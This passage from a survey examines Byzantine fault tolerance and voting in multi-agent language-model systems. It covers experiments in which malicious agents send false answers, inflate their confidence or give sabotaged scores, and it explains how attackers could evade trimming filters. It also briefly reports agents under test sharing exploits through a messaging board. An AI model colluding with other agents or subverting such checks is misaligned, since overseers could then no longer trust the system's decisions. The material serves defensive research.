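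The models can influence one another only through the vote. The vote can be a simple majority or a protocol like Castro and Liskov's. Models rarely write identical text, so the designer may first have to reduce their outputs to a few options, such as "brake" or "continue".

deVadoss and Artzt give the example of a car with five decision modules. Four classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and the fifth classifies it as a person, so the car drives on. That is the right decision if the fifth module is faulty, but if it is the only one whose sensor works in that light, the car hits a pedestrian. The vote has the same weakness as an aggregation rule that discards the only hospital whose patients have a rare disease. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a strict majority can miss a hazard that only one specialised module detects. Letting fewer modules trigger the brakes would catch more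 hazards but cause more false alarms.

### What the theorems assume about the models

The proofs behind 3*f* + 1 assume that honest participants follow a fixed protocol. In Castro and Liskov's system, a program determines what each honest computer sends after each message it receives. A language model told to "reach agreement" may reply differently to the same messages, so it can break the protocol while trying to cooperate.

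The designer also needs a reliable value for *f*. Engineers can estimate how often a computer breaks down, but the number of models that fail depends on the question. A panel of four may have no wrong members on an easy question and four on a hard one.

Finally, the failures must not all have the same cause. deVadoss and Artzt say that the guarantee no longer holds if one flaw affects more than *f* models, and that models with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. They recommend using different designs, training data and suppliers. Running agents separately does not ensure independence either. *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board* (Moon, 2026) describes agents under test that had exchanged messages.

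### Agents that fail to agree without an attacker

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language-model agents can agree on a number. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer one outcome to another. In every round, each agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

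When every agent is honest, a very simple program would always succeed by having each agent send its starting number and all of them adopt the lowest. But in 600 runs of the language models without any Byzantine agent, only 41.6% ended in valid agreement.

| Runs without Byzantine agents | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B (14 billion parameters) | 67.4% |
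| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that Byzantine agents may exist | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |

The warning made agreement less likely even though the group had no faulty members. The larger model also took about half as long to reach agreement without the warning.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones, all using the larger model. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result, so in protocol terms they lost liveness much more often than safety. A time-out does little harm if the group is deciding whether to approve a payment, but it can be dangerous if the group is controlling an aircraft.

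The Byzantine agents were weaker than those in the classical proofs, because they had to send the same message to everyone and could not impersonate other agents or block messages. But this definition of valid agreement is unusually strict. If all the agents start with different numbers, no method can guarantee validity against even one Byzantine agent, because the number they choose might be that agent's. The runs without Byzantine agents are therefore the clearest evidence of a weakness in the models themselves. Both models are small by 2026 standards and belong to one family, and the larger one did much better, so the results are weak evidence of how often the best current models would fail.

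### Moving the protocol into ordinary code

An ordinary program can do part of the work that the models do badly. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) gave a similar task to 15 honest agents based on a model with 3 billion parameters. Before an agent saw the others' numbers, a program removed the *f* highest and *f* lowest, as in the approximate agreement method of Dolev and colleagues. The language model then chose its next number from those that remained.

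Without the filter, the honest agents agreed in 70% of runs with no attackers, 10% with two and 30% with four. With the filter, they agreed in every run with two or four attackers. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the difference is large.

The designer does not need to know the exact number of attackers. When Anand and Pappas set *f* to six, the agents agreed in every run with zero, two or four attackers. With four attackers, this setting discards 12 of the 19 numbers. The remaining seven are close together, which makes it easier for the models to settle on one.

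However, the attackers did not know about the filter and were told to push towards the ends of the range, where it removes their numbers automatically. Anand and Pappas warn that an attacker who stays inside the honest range could evade the filter. Baruch and colleagues' attack on gradients works this way. Dolev and colleagues' deterministic method would still bring the honest numbers together under such an attack, but there is no proof that this happens when a language model chooses the next number.

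### How one honest agent can prevail against six

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report correct results with six malicious agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit of one third. Their method weights answers by confidence:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score. This is either the agent's own estimate or the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.
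2. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour has a higher confidence score.
3. The group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

With the internal classifier and every agent connected to every other, the number of agents answering correctly rose from one in seven to all seven, on both school mathematics and questions about safe behaviour. When the agents were asked for their own confidence instead, the group got 90% of the mathematics questions right but only 30% of the safety questions.

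The "malicious" agents in this experiment were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo when the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini. They made mistakes but did not try to deceive anyone, and they were often right. In the mathematics test with self-reported confidence, the seven agents' average accuracy before they communicated was 70%. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right about 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also used only ten questions per task, chosen because the stronger model tended to get them right and the weaker one wrong.

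A more careful experiment could still exceed the one-third limit without contradicting it, because the task is different. A lieutenant in the generals' problem knows only what the others report, and the proof of the limit depends on this. An agent with a mathematics question has evidence that no other agent controls. It can work out the answer or check a proposed one, so it can reject a false answer even if six others support it. The same is true of the honest checker who repeats a training step.

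The generals' problem also becomes trivial when only one participant is honest, because that participant has no other honest participant to agree with. Getting the right answer to a user is harder. One correct agent is enough if the user can check the answers, but otherwise the user cannot tell one honest agent from six dishonest agents that agree with one another.

### Scoring the neighbours' answers

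A real attacker would lie about its confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this on problems from a student mathematics competition, with three attackers and four honest agents that used GPT-5.6-sol. The attackers sent answers from a weaker model and claimed complete confidence. The honest agents had solved every problem on their own, but after they used the method of Zheng and colleagues, the majority of them was right on only 10% of the problems.

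Lee and colleagues replace the sender's confidence with the receiver's judgement. Let *F* be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any reliable agent may have:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It scores each neighbour's answer itself and ignores any confidence the neighbour reports.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to *F* of the lowest.
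4. It revises its answer using the ones that remain, and the process repeats.

This adapts the trimmed mean to written answers, except that an agent discards only low scores. At most *F* neighbours can be attackers whose answers score below those of every reliable agent. A reliable agent discards all of these answers, so every answer it keeps scores at least as well as the worst reliable one.

Discarding messages can split a sparse network into groups that no longer influence each other. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues require the network to be *(F + 1)-robust*, meaning that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside its group. A ring of four agents fails this requirement when *F* = 1. If the ring is divided into two neighbouring pairs, each agent has only one neighbour in the other pair and may discard that neighbour's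 answer. If all four agents can contact one another, each has two neighbours in the other pair and must keep at least one of their answers.

In the test with GPT-5.6-sol, a majority of the honest agents ended with the right answer to 93.3% of the problems, compared with 10% under the older method. But before communicating, a majority had the right answer to 100%, so they would have done better by ignoring the other agents. Communication is more useful when some honest agents are weak. In a test with four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one attacker, all connected to one another, the weaker agents' accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 55%, and the stronger agents' from 68% to 72%.

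The guarantee concerns scores, so its value depends on the agents' judgement. An agent that is confidently wrong may give low scores to correct answers and discard them. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, on groups of only seven or nine agents. An attacker that writes a persuasive false proof would test the scoring much harder than one that repeats a weaker model's mistakes.

### Choosing an answer without a leader

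Some systems separate the agents that write answers from those that judge them. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes BlockAgents, a system from 2024 in which one agent leads a debate and the others vote on its proposal. If the leader is Byzantine, the group may have to start again with another leader, and each attempt requires more calls to slow language models. Even when the leader is honest, the others may accept its mediocre answer when a better one is available.

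DecentLLMs, a system built by Jo and Park, has no leader. Several workers answer the question at the same time. Evaluators give every answer five scores, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, and exchange these scores using a protocol that prevents them from sending different scores to different recipients. Each evaluator then calculates the geometric median of the scores for each answer, and the answer with the highest result wins.

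On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park estimated that leader-based systems would get 64 right if two-thirds of the agents had to approve an answer, and 50 if a simple majority was enough. They did not run those systems in full, but assumed that the leader's proposal was always roughly the worst one that could win enough votes, which makes the comparison too favourable to their own design. The more reliable advantage is that Byzantine agents did not slow DecentLLMs down, while the simulated leader-based systems took longer with each additional Byzantine leader. The evaluators in DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to agree however many were Byzantine, which is still far too slow for controlling a vehicle.

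The system is vulnerable when honest evaluators disagree. In one test, eight honest evaluators were joined by a growing number of Byzantine ones, which gave full marks to a sabotaged answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators, but chose the sabotaged one with seven, still a minority of the 15.

The geometric median limits how far false scores can move the result, but the remaining error can still change the ranking. The same can happen with the ordinary median. The honest evaluators gave one correct answer total scores from 19 to 100, and gave the sabotaged answer scores from 0 to 39. Adding seven zeros to the correct answer's scores would lower its median to 19, and adding seven scores of 100 to the sabotaged answer's would raise its median to 39, ranking it above the correct answer.

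### How often different models make the same mistake

All these methods work better if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured, across more than 350 models, how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. In one set of results, covering 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another, covering 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

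Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak models with better ones therefore reduces the number of mistakes but makes the remaining ones harder to outvote.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, translates this overlap into a number of independent votes. Let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong on the same questions. A panel of *k* models then provides about as much information as

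$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling: if the correlation stays above zero, adding agents does not make the share of correct votes ever more predictable.

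The majority vote of Kohli's nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time. Nine independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with an expected number below one if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, that answer was wrong about one time in 11.

Some of these errors may reflect ambiguous questions rather than faults in the models. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the most common choice of 100 people, who often disagreed. But the same pattern appears where the answers are less a matter of opinion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got questions about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of all the questions, while the best single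 model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one.

### When a vote still helps

Comparing a panel with its best member assumes the user knows which member is best. Kohli's nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, so someone picking one at random would have gained about 4.5 percentage points, on average, by using the vote instead. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that combining models helps to the extent that it makes errors less correlated. Asking one model the same question repeatedly does little, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

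Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two answers was better. The table shows their results on 400 pairs of answers with a known winner. The five small models have freely available weights, and the six leading ones include three versions of Gemini.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
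|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At 92% accuracy, this means that when one is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Their vote was wrong on 6.7% of pairs, while a vote of three independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong on about 1.8%.

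This correlation also undermines the proposal to use four models to tolerate one fault. When one leading model fails on a question, a second is more likely than not to fail too, and the guarantee does not cover two failures.

The small models' mistakes overlapped little with those of the leading models, so adding them provided more independent information. But the small models also made many more mistakes, so the vote of all eleven was less accurate on these pairs than the vote of the best three. On a second dataset, the vote of all eleven was more accurate, by 71.3% to 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to measure shared errors and choose a voting method. The examples need to resemble the cases the panel will face, but in a safety-critical system the most dangerous cases may be too rare to include.

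Voting is most useful against a failure that affects only one member. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI agents. The 48 programs that passed the entry tests came from five agent systems and were written in three programming languages. In a million tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent.

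Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each.

The most common shared mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be smaller. Programs by different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same tests, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.
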